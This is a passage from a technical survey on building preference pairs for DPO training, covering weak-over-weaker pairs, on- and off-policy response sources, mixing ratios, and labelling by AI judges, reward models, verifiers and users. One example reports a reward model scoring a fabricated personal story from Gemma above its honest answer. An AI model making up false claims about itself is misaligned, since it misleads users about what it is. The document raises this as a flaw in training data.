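| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 73.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3, 4B over 1.7B | 74.7 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B over 1.5B | 77.2 | 74.5 |
| All three sets mixed | 74.9 | 72.7 |

Every source helped both students. The mixture did worse than the best single source, so adding more weak pairs doesn't always help. Sun and colleagues scored higher, 79.3 for Qwen3-8B, by training separately on each set and merging the resulting weight changes. The baseline for Tülu3-8B is far above the one Geng and colleagues measured for their Tülu model on MATH (78.2 against 31.2), so only the gains are comparable.

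They also checked the size labels against known answers. Only about a fifth of the pairs had one right and one wrong answer. Among those, the larger model was right in 66 to 67 percent of the maths pairs. DPO improved the students anyway, which suggests that it can work despite many wrong labels if the errors aren't systematic. In the remaining pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the check doesn't show which response was better.

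The approach has also failed. Pairs from ZeroSearch, a family of models trained to use a simulated search engine, lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a test of multi-step questions by 1.3 points, although the chosen responses came from a 7B model and the rejected ones from a 3B model. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two models were trained in environments of different difficulty, so the larger one wasn't simply a better version of the smaller one. Their other search experiments used ORPO, which adds an SFT term to a preference loss, because DPO had cut the share of correctly formatted outputs from 97 to 83 percent.

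Developers have used weak-over-weaker pairs to train released models. Geng and Lambert report that the final DPO data for Olmo 3, Allen AI's fully open model from late 2025, included such pairs, and that the team behind SmolLM3, another open model, arrived at a similar setup. They also report problems that the controlled experiments hadn't shown. Some models called themselves ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen after training. One SFT model that scored below another before DPO scored far above it afterwards, so builders should test candidate pairs on the exact SFT model they plan to train.

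## Pairs from the model itself, from other models, or from both

In the cheap datasets of the previous section, other models wrote both responses in each pair, so the pairs were entirely off-policy. A builder can also sample responses from the student and pay only for scoring them. Which source works better depends on the task, how much training the student has already had, and how the builder combines the two sources.

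### What changes with the author

A change in probability matters only for text that the student might write. Suppose the student answers the train question correctly 60 percent of the time, makes one common mistake 30 percent of the time, and makes one rare mistake once in a thousand tries. Suppose also that training on a pair cuts the rejected answer's weight to 37 percent of its old value, a fall of 1 in log-probability. If the rejected answer is the common mistake, the correct answer's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.74 after the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. If it is the rare mistake, the correct answer's probability rises only to 0.6004. The DPO margin, and therefore the loss, is the same in both cases.

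The basic argument for on-policy pairs is that the rejected response is a mistake the student really makes, so lowering its probability changes the student's output.

Off-policy pairs can include excellent answers that the student rarely writes. If the student writes such an answer only once in a thousand tries, a batch of eight samples will contain it less than 1 percent of the time, so the labeller can rarely choose it. A stronger model or a person can supply it.

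On-policy sampling also produces few pairs when prompts are very easy or very hard for the model. If a verifier checks eight independent samples per prompt, a model that is right 70 percent of the time gives at least one right and one wrong answer on 94 percent of prompts. That share falls to 34 percent at 95 percent accuracy and to 15 percent at 2 percent accuracy.

Unfamiliar text also has a larger effect on the student's weights. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability $p$, raising its score slightly raises its log-probability by $1-p$ times as much, which is 0.1 times for a token at 0.9 and 0.99 times for a token at 0.01. A response full of low-probability tokens therefore causes large updates. These updates teach the student something new when the response is the chosen one, but when it is the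 rejected one, they suppress text the student wouldn't have written anyway. Because all responses share the same weights, that suppression can spread to text the student would have written.

### Degrees of on-policy

In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" strictly means sampled from the model's current weights. People building DPO pairs usually sample once from the SFT model before training, so the responses are slightly out of date after the first update. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) counts samples from either the SFT model or the current model as on-policy.

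Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, measure the distance with a "consistency weight", which they took from an earlier variant of DPO called WPO:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

The numerator is the probability the student gives to the next token in the response. The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the student. If the student gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the denominator is 0.66, so the first token has a ratio of 1.21 and the others have ratios of 0.15. The weight is the geometric mean of these ratios over the response, and a value near 1 means the text resembles the student's own output.

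With Google's Gemma-2-9B-it as the student, its own responses had a weight of 0.91, and those from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had a weight of 0.54. A builder can compute these weights from the student's token probabilities before training.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Chosen response by | Rejected response by | What separates the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on-policy | Student | Student | Whatever the labeller prefers |
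| Both off-policy | Other models or people | Other models or people | The label, plus any differences in habit between the authors |
| Outside chosen, own rejected | Another model or a person | Student | Quality and authorship, always in the same direction |
| Mixed dataset | Either | Either | Varies from pair to pair |

The third arrangement is common because it is convenient. A maths dataset already contains a correct solution for each problem, so the builder only has to collect the student's wrong answers. But Pan and colleagues showed that when the rejected responses are kept up to date with the student, this arrangement is close to SFT on the chosen responses, which limits the student to the level of the outside author.

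A mixed dataset can combine whole pairs of different kinds, or it can put one response of each kind into a pair and let the score decide which is chosen. In the second version, the student's response sometimes wins, so authorship doesn't predict the label as reliably. (The reverse of the third arrangement, with the student's response as chosen and a weaker model's as rejected, also exists.)

### Early evidence for on-policy data

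*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared types of training methods on simplified decision problems, synthetic language tasks and two full-scale preference datasets. Methods that sampled new responses during training, or that lowered the probability of poor responses, generally beat methods that only imitated good ones. The benefit of sampling was clearest when the starting model rarely wrote the best responses. When it already gave them high probability, imitating responses from a fixed dataset could work well.

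The on-policy methods in this comparison could reach good answers that a single batch of samples would almost never contain, because they sampled again as the model changed. Each round could move the student a little closer to those answers, so the next round's samples were better. Sampling once from the SFT model provides only the first of these steps. Tajwar and colleagues classify DPO as an offline method because it does no sampling during training, so their results support sampling during training more directly than they support any particular way of building a DPO dataset.

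Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, compared DPO pairs written by the model being trained with pairs from other sources. They trained two sizes of Baichuan2, a Chinese-English model, on problems from the MATH benchmark. For the on-policy pairs, the model wrote eight solutions per problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and worst, using the official solution as a guide. After removing problems whose solutions were all good or all bad, they had 5,826 pairs. For the off-policy pairs, they used the official solutions as chosen and answers from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model, as rejected. GPT-4 then graded the trained models' answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers with full marks, averaged over two maths tests.

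| Chosen / rejected | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Student / student | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Official solution / student | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Student / Qwen1.5-7B | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Official solution / Qwen1.5-7B | 26.8 | 46.6 |

With the 13B student, only the fully on-policy pairs gave a clear gain, and both datasets that used Qwen's answers as the rejected ones made the student worse. The 33B results are less clear, because fully off-policy pairs came second and nearly matched on-policy pairs (54.6 against 54.8) when answers with 4 points also counted as good.

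GPT-4 selected the on-policy responses by quality, while the off-policy responses were labeled good or bad based only on their source. Some of the on-policy advantage may therefore come from better labels.

Yan and colleagues explain the result with the gradient of the loss with respect to the probabilities themselves. This gradient is larger for the rejected response than for the chosen one by the factor $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. If the chosen response has probability 0.1 and the rejected one 0.001, the factor is 100, and it grows without limit as the rejected response becomes less likely. A response from another model starts with a low probability, so the factor becomes large sooner.

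The effect on the weights is smaller than the argument implies. DPO updates them through log-probabilities, and the two responses have coefficients of equal size in the gradient formula in the first section. The smaller $1-p$ effect remains. The paper's measurements do fit the general idea, since the probability of the rejected responses fell most slowly in the fully on-policy runs.

### Tasks with right answers and open-ended tasks

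Li and Khashabi noticed that earlier comparisons often changed the training algorithm along with the data, so they kept DPO fixed and changed only the source of the responses. They hypothesized that on-policy data helps mainly on tasks where an answer is objectively right or wrong, and that the source makes little difference on open-ended tasks.

They used 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The off-policy pairs came from the dataset's pool of 17 models, and the on-policy pairs from the student's own samples. One reward model chose the better and worse response in both cases. They then sorted the AlpacaEval prompts by type and compared win rates. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the differences were:

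| Prompt type | On-policy minus off-policy |
|---|---|
| Maths | +5.7 |
| Coding | +7.0 |
| Creative writing | −2.9 |
| Personal recommendations | −3.3 |

Off-policy data was better than on-policy data on the open-ended prompts, which went a little beyond the hypothesis that they would be about equal. Response length didn't explain the split.

One reason for the split could be that the student can often solve right-or-wrong tasks by itself, so it benefits most from correcting its own mistakes. Creative tasks have many good answers, and a pool of 17 models contains styles that the student would rarely try.

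The evidence for the split is weak, though. Li and Khashabi sorted AlpacaEval's 805 prompts into 16 types, about 50 per type on average, so differences of three points on one type could be noise. An LLM also judged the maths prompts by comparing responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, without checking answers against a key.

Maths scores can improve without on-policy data. Geng and colleagues' pairs of Qwen responses raised the Tülu student's GSM8K score, although the student wrote none of them. The experiment didn't include on-policy pairs for the same prompts, so it doesn't show which source would have done better.

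### Mixing the two sources

Li and Khashabi's mixing method, SimpleMix, draws training responses from the student and from an existing dataset with equal probability, then runs ordinary DPO. Every method used the same number of pairs and one pass over the data. The table shows AlpacaEval scores for models trained with UltraFeedback and with HelpSteer2, another public preference dataset.

| Student and dataset | No DPO | Off-policy | On-policy | Half and half |
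|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, UltraFeedback | 8.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, HelpSteer2 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 24.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.4 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

Training on pairs from the model itself and training on pairs from other models gave scores within about a point of each other in every row, and training on a mixture scored higher than both every time. The headline gain of 6.03 points over the single-source methods matches the average gain for only the Tülu student. The same calculation gives 3.0 for the Llama student.

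The mixture also had the highest average score across eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and instruction following, but by smaller margins. For the Tülu student on UltraFeedback, it scored 61.1, compared with 60.0 for off-policy data and 59.7 for on-policy data. SimpleMix also beat two more complicated ways of combining the sources, one of which changes the loss.

Li and Khashabi tested whether the outside data helps only because it is more varied. They asked Llama to write different answers, and separately raised its sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Both methods scored below ordinary on-policy data (21.4 for prompting and 26.2 to 26.9 for the higher temperatures, against 27.3). The reward model also gave the responses lower scores as the temperature rose, so the added variety came with worse answers.

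Among the proportions tested, an equal split did best for both students. The score rose further when only the 40 percent of UltraFeedback pairs with the highest total reward were kept and mixed with the same number of on-policy pairs.

Pan and colleagues mixed in much less on-policy data. They picked 10 or 20 percent of the UltraFeedback prompts, had the Tülu student write eight responses to each, and paired the one with the highest reward with the existing chosen response. In the written procedure, whichever of the two scores higher becomes the chosen response. But the main text describes the new responses as rejected ones, and the reported average chosen score doesn't change, so the student's responses may never have been chosen.

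| Chosen responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best tier | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 76.9 |
| Best tier | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 | 76.7 |
| Best tier | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 | 76.2 |
| Poorer tier | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 | 76.5 |
| Poorer tier | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 | 76.3 |
| Poorer tier | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 | 76.5 |

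Pan and colleagues found that replacing a tenth of the pairs with on-policy data added 4.9 AlpacaEval points when the chosen responses were good and 1.9 when they were poor. They conclude that on-policy data increases the benefit of good chosen responses but can't make up for poor ones.

The baseline for the poorer tier seems to be wrong. Its average chosen score, −4.18, is that of the Medium tier, but its benchmark scores are those of Low over Worst. Medium over Worst scored 26.7 on AlpacaEval in the earlier experiment. Using that baseline would cut the gain to 1.0 point at 10 percent and 0.7 at 20 percent, which would make the contrast between good and poor chosen responses sharper.

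Doubling the on-policy share from 10 to 20 percent added nothing in either group, whereas Li and Khashabi found the best result at 50 percent. Both studies trained the same Tülu student on UltraFeedback prompts with the same reward model and beta, but their outside data differed in quality. Pan and colleagues used the best of five responses per prompt as the chosen one, and their off-policy pairs alone raised AlpacaEval by 21.8 points over the SFT model. Li and Khashabi used pairs of two responses from the original model pool, and even their half-and-half mixture gained only 12.1 points. The evaluation settings and number of training passes also differed, so the gains aren't strictly comparable. Still, a gap that large suggests that a builder with mediocre off-policy pairs should improve the chosen responses before tuning the mixing ratio.

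### When the outside response always wins

Wang and colleagues normally scored five responses per prompt with a reward model and paired the best with the worst. They also tried taking the chosen response from a strong outside model and the rejected one from the student, dropping any pair in which the student's response scored higher. They report that this did worse than using only the student's responses, but give no figures.

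They attribute this to noisy labels, since the student's response was always rejected even though it was sometimes better. But they had already removed the pairs in which the student's response scored higher, so such mislabelling can't be the main cause unless the reward model was often wrong.

The more likely cause seems to be that when the outside model always wins, authorship predicts the label perfectly, so the student can lower the loss by moving towards the outside model's phrasing as easily as by writing better answers. Choosing pairs by score from one author's responses removes that shortcut. When the chosen response comes from an outside model and the rejected one from the student, the optimum at a beta of 1 is a copy of the outside model, as described in the first section. Copying is a bad outcome for a student that has already had extensive training, because it would have to give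 up its own habits.

Yan and colleagues' maths results were similar. Training on pairs that preferred official solutions to the student's own answers barely changed either Baichuan model's performance. But Pan and colleagues' version, with strong chosen responses and fresh rejected ones, did about as well as ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval, though worse on IFEval. Their student had had SFT but no preference training, whereas Wang and colleagues mostly used models whose developers had already finished post-training them.

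### Borrowing only the first few words

Wang and colleagues' own method, InCo-DPO, keeps most of each response on-policy. A stronger model writes the first few tokens, and the student writes the rest. They based this on a measurement on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the reward of the first 100 tokens correlated at 0.81 with the reward of the full response, so a better opening should lead to a better response. They lowered the student's sampling temperature from 0.8 to 0.6 to keep the continuation close to what the student usually writes, then scored five responses and paired the best with the worst.

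| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, no DPO | 22.6 | 47.9 |
| AlpacaEval, off-policy pairs | 46.9 | 65.8 |
| AlpacaEval, on-policy pairs | 48.1 | 68.4 |
| AlpacaEval, borrowed opening | 50.6 | 71.9 |
| Consistency weight, off-policy | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Consistency weight, on-policy | 1.01 | 0.91 |
| Consistency weight, borrowed opening | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the opening, which was eight tokens long for Llama and four for Gemma. For Gemma, the average reward rose from 0.147 to 0.150, close to the 0.151 of the fully off-policy responses, while the consistency weight hardly changed. With openings longer than about ten tokens, the reward rose only slowly and the consistency weight kept falling. The results also held on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, where Gemma's score rose from 56.8 with on-policy pairs to 60.8.

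Some of the gain may come from tuning. Wang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and opening length for their own method but took the settings for on-policy DPO from earlier work.

One of their examples also shows that a false response can score higher than a true one. The prompt asked for an event in which the writer had a positive impact on someone's life. Gemma's own response, which said that a language model has no personal experiences, scored 0.08. When given the opening "A few years ago", Gemma made up a story about tutoring a girl named Sarah, and the score rose to 0.23. Training on such pairs rewards the model for making false claims about itself.

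In the same study, a version of Mistral 7B with only SFT scored much higher on AlpacaEval when trained on off-policy pairs from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than when trained on its own pairs. Wang and colleagues think that a model with little post-training suffers less from unfamiliar text, so the higher quality of the outside responses outweighs the harm. This explanation fits the difference between students in the previous subsection, but it rests on comparing a few models that also differ in other ways. Size may matter as well. For Gemma-2-2B-it, which is fully post-trained but much smaller, the two sources gave nearly equal scores (50.7 off-policy, 50.4 on-policy).

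### Signs of a bad mix

DPO can raise a model's score on a chat benchmark while weakening its other abilities. When Li and Khashabi trained the Tülu student on UltraFeedback, off-policy pairs alone and on-policy pairs alone each added about six points on AlpacaEval, but MMLU dropped from 63.7 to 58.8 and 58.7, respectively. With a mixture of the two, MMLU was 63.6. This drop didn't occur on HelpSteer2 or with the Llama student, so it is hard to predict from the type of data alone. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, a small share of on-policy pairs raised AlpacaEval and GSM8K but lowered TruthfulQA by about two points.

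DPO can also lower a model's maths score, as it did for Baichuan2-13B when the rejected responses were off-policy. Chat scores alone would not reveal this, so every comparison of sources should include at least one benchmark with checkable answers.

Using pairs from outside models is also risky because results can vary widely from one model to another. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it on off-policy pairs from three models of about 70 billion parameters. Pairs from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B gave AlpacaEval scores of 65.8 and 65.9, but pairs from Athene-70B gave only 57.2, over 11 points below the score from the student's own pairs. So a model's reputation is a poor guide to whether its responses suit a particular student.

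A very fast drop in the log-probability of the rejected responses during training suggests that DPO is mainly suppressing text the student model did not generate.

Too much on-policy data may also cause problems. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work that reports unstable training and sharp drops in performance, so they kept the on-policy share at 20 percent or below. Li and Khashabi tried a range of ratios and found no clear pattern in how much the results varied.

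### Choosing for a task and a budget

For maths, code and other tasks with a verifier, the student's own samples are the natural starting point, because they are easy to check and the wrong ones are mistakes it actually makes. In Wang and colleagues' tests, five samples per prompt gave the best balance of compute and performance, and Yan and colleagues used eight. On prompts where the student is almost never right, the chosen response needs outside help. Giving the student the opening of an outside solution to complete keeps more of the text on-policy than using the whole solution.

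For general conversation, a good public dataset with a small on-policy share is the cheapest mixture supported by evidence. Sampling eight responses for each of Pan and colleagues' 41,633 prompts would require generating and scoring about 333,000 responses, but a 10 percent share needs only about 33,000. An equal split is worth trying with a larger budget, especially if the public pairs are of average quality. If there is no money for sampling, purely off-policy pairs are reasonable for open-ended tasks and for a student fresh from SFT. They are riskier for a model that has already had full post-training, where the student's own responses or a borrowed opening did better in most of the tests.

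In a mixed pair, the higher-scoring response should be the chosen one, unless the builder wants the student to imitate the outside author. In that case, SFT on the outside responses gives a similar result and needs no rejected responses.

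## Labelling pairs with AI judges, reward models and rules

The best mixtures in the previous section used a reward model to decide which response to mark as chosen. Every pair needs such a label, and DPO can't correct a wrong one.

### Six ways to label a pair

| Labeller | Task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Read the prompt and both responses, then pick the better one | A choice, sometimes with a "tie" option |
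| LLM judge, comparing | The same, following a written instruction | "First" or "second" |
| LLM judge, scoring | Rate one response against a description of each score | A number, often from 1 to 5 |
| Reward model | Score one response, without instructions | A number with no fixed range |
| Verifier | Run unit tests, or compare the final answer with a known one | Pass or fail |
| Rule | Apply a fact about where the responses came from | A label for every pair |

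People are the most expensive labellers. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) gives a low-end estimate of $1.30 a pair, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. People also disagree with each other. When two members of the paper's team judged the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks, they agreed on 80 percent for general helpfulness but only 60 percent for summaries.

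A judge that compares two responses costs about a hundredth as much. Banerjee and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the judge and paid one cent per helpfulness pair and two cents per summary pair. Almost all of that went on judging ($1,053 of $1,068 for helpfulness), because they collected 32 verdicts per pair and took the majority. A single verdict cost about 0.03 cents. They dropped the 754 of 105,882 helpfulness pairs whose verdicts split evenly.

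When a prompt has many candidate responses, scoring each one takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair. Sixteen responses need 16 scores, while comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons. A knockout tournament needs only 15, and *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) used one to select responses for DPO. The main drawback of scoring is ties, since two good responses often both get a 4. Some judges also give higher scores than others. In *Fixing It in Post* (2025), Qwen2-72B rated too many prompts "excellent", while Llama-3.3-70B spread its ratings more evenly. A pair therefore shouldn't combine scores from two different judges.

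A reward model usually takes less compute than an AI judge, because it outputs one number instead of text. Developers typically train it on existing preference labels with the loss $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are its scores for the chosen and rejected responses. Any consistent error in those labels carries over to the scores. Exact ties between scores are rare, so a reward model will rank two responses even when neither is better.

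A verifier costs almost nothing to run, and style doesn't affect its result. It can't rank two correct answers, or two wrong ones. It makes mistakes when the check is flawed. Weak unit tests pass broken code, and a strict match can reject 1/2 when the answer key has 0.5. Even without a verifier, code seems easier to label than other tasks. Djuhera and colleagues found fewer disputed labels in a code dataset than in general ones, and suggest this is because syntax errors and missing features are easy to spot.

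Rules can label pairs at no cost. One rule, used in the weak-over-weaker datasets, marks the larger model's response as chosen. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), a Reddit comment counts as better than an earlier one on the same post if it has the higher score. Scores come from votes, which also depend on humour and visibility, and the responses are forum comments rather than assistant answers. In Banerjee and colleagues' tests, training on SHP left all three student models worse than the untrained base models.

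*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published error rates of 19 to 37 percent for crowdworkers, 15 to about 41 percent for AI feedback and 21 to 37 percent for reward models. The tasks and reference labels differed, so these ranges don't show which method is most accurate.

### Errors that always point the same way

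Random mistakes partly cancel out over many pairs. A judge's habits don't, because they push the student in the same direction each time.

Position bias is a tendency to pick a response because of its place in the prompt. According to *UDA* (2025), some models pick the first response too often, and others pick the last too often. Randomising the order turns this bias into noise. If a judge always picked the first response, 32 verdicts in random order would split roughly evenly, and the label would be random.

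Changing the order of the responses does not correct a judge's length bias. Most judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026) favoured longer responses, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones, so builders have to measure the bias of the judge they use. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that handle both images and text were swayed more by a wordier version of the same answer than by a change in order.

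Judges can also favour their own style. On Arena-Hard prompts, *UDA* compared each model's ratings of its own answers with other judges' ratings of them. The difference ranged from −38 to +90 percent, so some models underrate themselves. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may rate its own text highly because the text is better. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. This matters most for mixed pairs, where a judge from the same family as one of the two answering models could decide many labels by style.

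### What a wrong label does to the update

Take a pair in which response A is truly better than response B. At the start of training, when every pair has a weight of 1/2, a correct label moves the parameters in proportion to

$$u = \frac{\beta}{2}\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(A\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(B\mid x)\right]$$

A wrong label swaps A and B, which turns $u$ into $-u$. If each label has the same probability $e$ of being wrong, whatever the pair, the average update is

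$$(1-e)\,u + e\,(-u) = (1-2e)\,u$$

Each wrong label cancels a right one. Among 100 similar pairs, 20 wrong labels cancel 20 right ones and leave the signal of 60.

| Wrong labels | Average initial signal | Pairs needed to compensate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1× |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6× |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8× |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3× |
| 40% | 20% | 25× |
| 50% | 0% | No number is enough |

The last column comes from a bound in *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024). For a simplified model and a loss that corrects for flipped labels, the paper proves that the gap to the best possible model is at most proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs and $d$ the number of parameters. Keeping this bound the same as with no flipped labels requires $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs.

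Wrong labels do more damage later in training. Suppose the model has learned to favour the truly better responses by a margin of 2. A correctly labelled pair then has a weight of 0.12. A mislabelled pair has a margin of −2 and a weight of 0.88, so it counts about seven times as much. With 20 percent wrong labels, the average push is 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.88 = −0.08, which moves the model back towards the worse responses. The average push is zero at a margin of 1.39, where the model predicts that the better response wins 80 percent of the time. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the general result that, when labels are flipped at random at rate $e$, the predicted preference for the better response settles at $1-e$.

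### Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

Gao and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model and treated its rankings as ground truth. They used T5-Large, a much smaller model, to generate eight responses per prompt and grouped these at random into four pairs. They then corrupted up to half of the labels and measured how often the DPO-trained model beat the SFT model.

At noise rates below 30 percent, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The student still beat the SFT model more than half the time when 45 percent of the labels were wrong, but less than half the time when the labels were completely random. Raising beta or the dropout rate didn't help.

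The experiments compared purely random label flips, flips that were more likely when the two scores were close, and random errors in the scores themselves. All three did similar harm at the same error rate. None consistently favours one kind of response, as a judge with a length bias does, so the finding doesn't apply to biased labels.

Wang, Liu and colleagues repeated the test with newer models on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-5.

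| Student, dataset | DPO, no added flips | DPO, 20% flipped | DPO, 40% flipped | Corrected loss, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, dialogue | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, summaries | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 | 71.3 |

Flipping 20 percent of the labels lowered the win rate by 5 to 8.5 points, and flipping 40 percent lowered it by 16 to 19. The true noise rates are higher than 20 and 40 percent because the original labels already contain errors.

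The last column uses a modified loss, $-\log\frac{e^m+a}{e^m+1}$, where $m$ is the DPO margin and $a$ is a setting that depends on the expected share of wrong labels. When $a$ is zero, this is ordinary DPO. Otherwise, a pair with a very negative margin gets almost no weight, so the labels most likely to be wrong have little effect on training. The modified loss also beat DPO when Wang, Liu and colleagues flipped no labels (90.8 against 85.4 in the first row), which fits the view that the original labels are noisy.

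In two earlier tests, the measured harm from flipped labels varied with the set-up. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), raising the share of flipped labels from 10 to 30 percent lowered DPO's win rate against a fixed opponent only from 83.0 to 79.6 percent. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), raising it from 0 to 40 percent lowered the model's accuracy at predicting preferences from 63.6 to 55.2 percent, where random guessing would score 50 percent.

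### Different labellers on the same pairs

Real labellers' errors aren't random, so comparing their labels directly is more informative than flipping labels artificially. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained small annotator models, with 125 million and 500 million parameters, on 30 percent of the human labels in three datasets. The annotators labelled the other 70 percent, and DPO then ran on those pairs with either the human labels or the annotators' labels. The score is how often a reward model rated the student's response above the response from the student's SFT model.

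| Student | Human labels | Tiny annotator's labels | The same, weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 58.4 | 57.9 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 |

The annotators agreed with the human labels on about 64 percent of Anthropic's dialogue pairs. If the human labels were all correct, 36 percent of the annotators' labels would be wrong and only 28 percent of the signal would remain. The students still did equally well.

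Noise in the human labels is a more likely explanation than mistakes on close pairs being less harmful, since Gao and colleagues tested such mistakes and did not find them less harmful. The comparison is also flawed because, before DPO, each student went through SFT on the responses its own labeller had chosen, so poor labels could produce a weaker SFT model that was easier to beat. Afzali and colleagues also report only single runs.

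Their rule weights each pair's loss by $2p-1$, where $p$ is the annotator's estimated probability that the pair's label is right. Since $e = 1-p$, this weight equals $1-2e$, the share of the signal that a label with error probability $e$ carries on average.

How a builder gets a label from a judge also affects results. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) used a limited number of trusted labels to train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a judge's internal activations as input. For the weakest quarter of judges, stated verdicts were right 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, while the probe was right 65 percent of the time. DPO on the probe's labels beat DPO on the stated verdicts in four of five set-ups and tied in the fifth. In a small human evaluation, *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) found that DPO with probe labels clearly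 beat DPO with random labels but trailed DPO with the original labels.

### Labels from a chatbot's users

Chat services sometimes show a user two answers and let them click the better one. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) studies how to turn these clicks into training data. Users know what they wanted from their question, but they have no reason to be careful, and the service can't check their care with test questions because users write the prompts.

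Cai and Li's solution is to take the two answers from two different models, A and B. Suppose careful people prefer A's answer in a share $\mu$ of comparisons, which a builder can estimate from a few dozen expert labels. The chance that a particular user picks A is then

$$\tfrac12 + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac12)$$

Here $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. If $\mu$ is 0.74, a user with an attentiveness of 0.98 picks A about 37 times in 50, and one with 0.2 picks it about 27 times. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users and then infers each user's level. A user who clicks at random with probability $1-\eta$ mislabels $(1-\eta)/2$ of the pairs. This is the flip rate $e$, so the remaining signal, $1-2e$, equals $\eta$.

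The experiments simulated 400 users, each making 50 comparisons. A reward model supplied the careful choices, and the rest were random. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct wrote the answers. The table gives the DPO-trained model's win rate over the model it started from.

| Prompts | Simulated users | All labels | Most attentive 80% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 80% careful (0.98), 20% careless (0.2) | 63% | 67% |
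| UltraFeedback | Mixed, averaging 0.75 | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | 80% careful (0.98), 20% careless (0.2) | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mixed, averaging 0.75 | 67% | 68% |

Filtering helped in every case where the two models really differed, although it removed a fifth of the data. On UltraFeedback, with a mix of careful and careless users, the filtered win rate was 64 percent whether A won 98 or 74 percent of comparisons. When both answers came from the same model, filtering left the win rate at 59 percent, because careful and careless users then pick A equally often. Filtering by the users' true attentiveness, which no service could know, gave 67 percent in all three cases.

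These results are a best case because the simulated users behaved almost exactly as the algorithm assumes. Real people may read short answers closely and skim long ones. Someone who prefers model B's style would also look careless, so the filter could remove minority preferences along with random clicks.

### Judged synthetic pairs against human ones

Early preference datasets relied on human annotators. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgements. A year later, Hugging Face's Zephyr-7B made AI labels popular for DPO. It is a Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback pairs, with GPT-4's scores determining which response was chosen.

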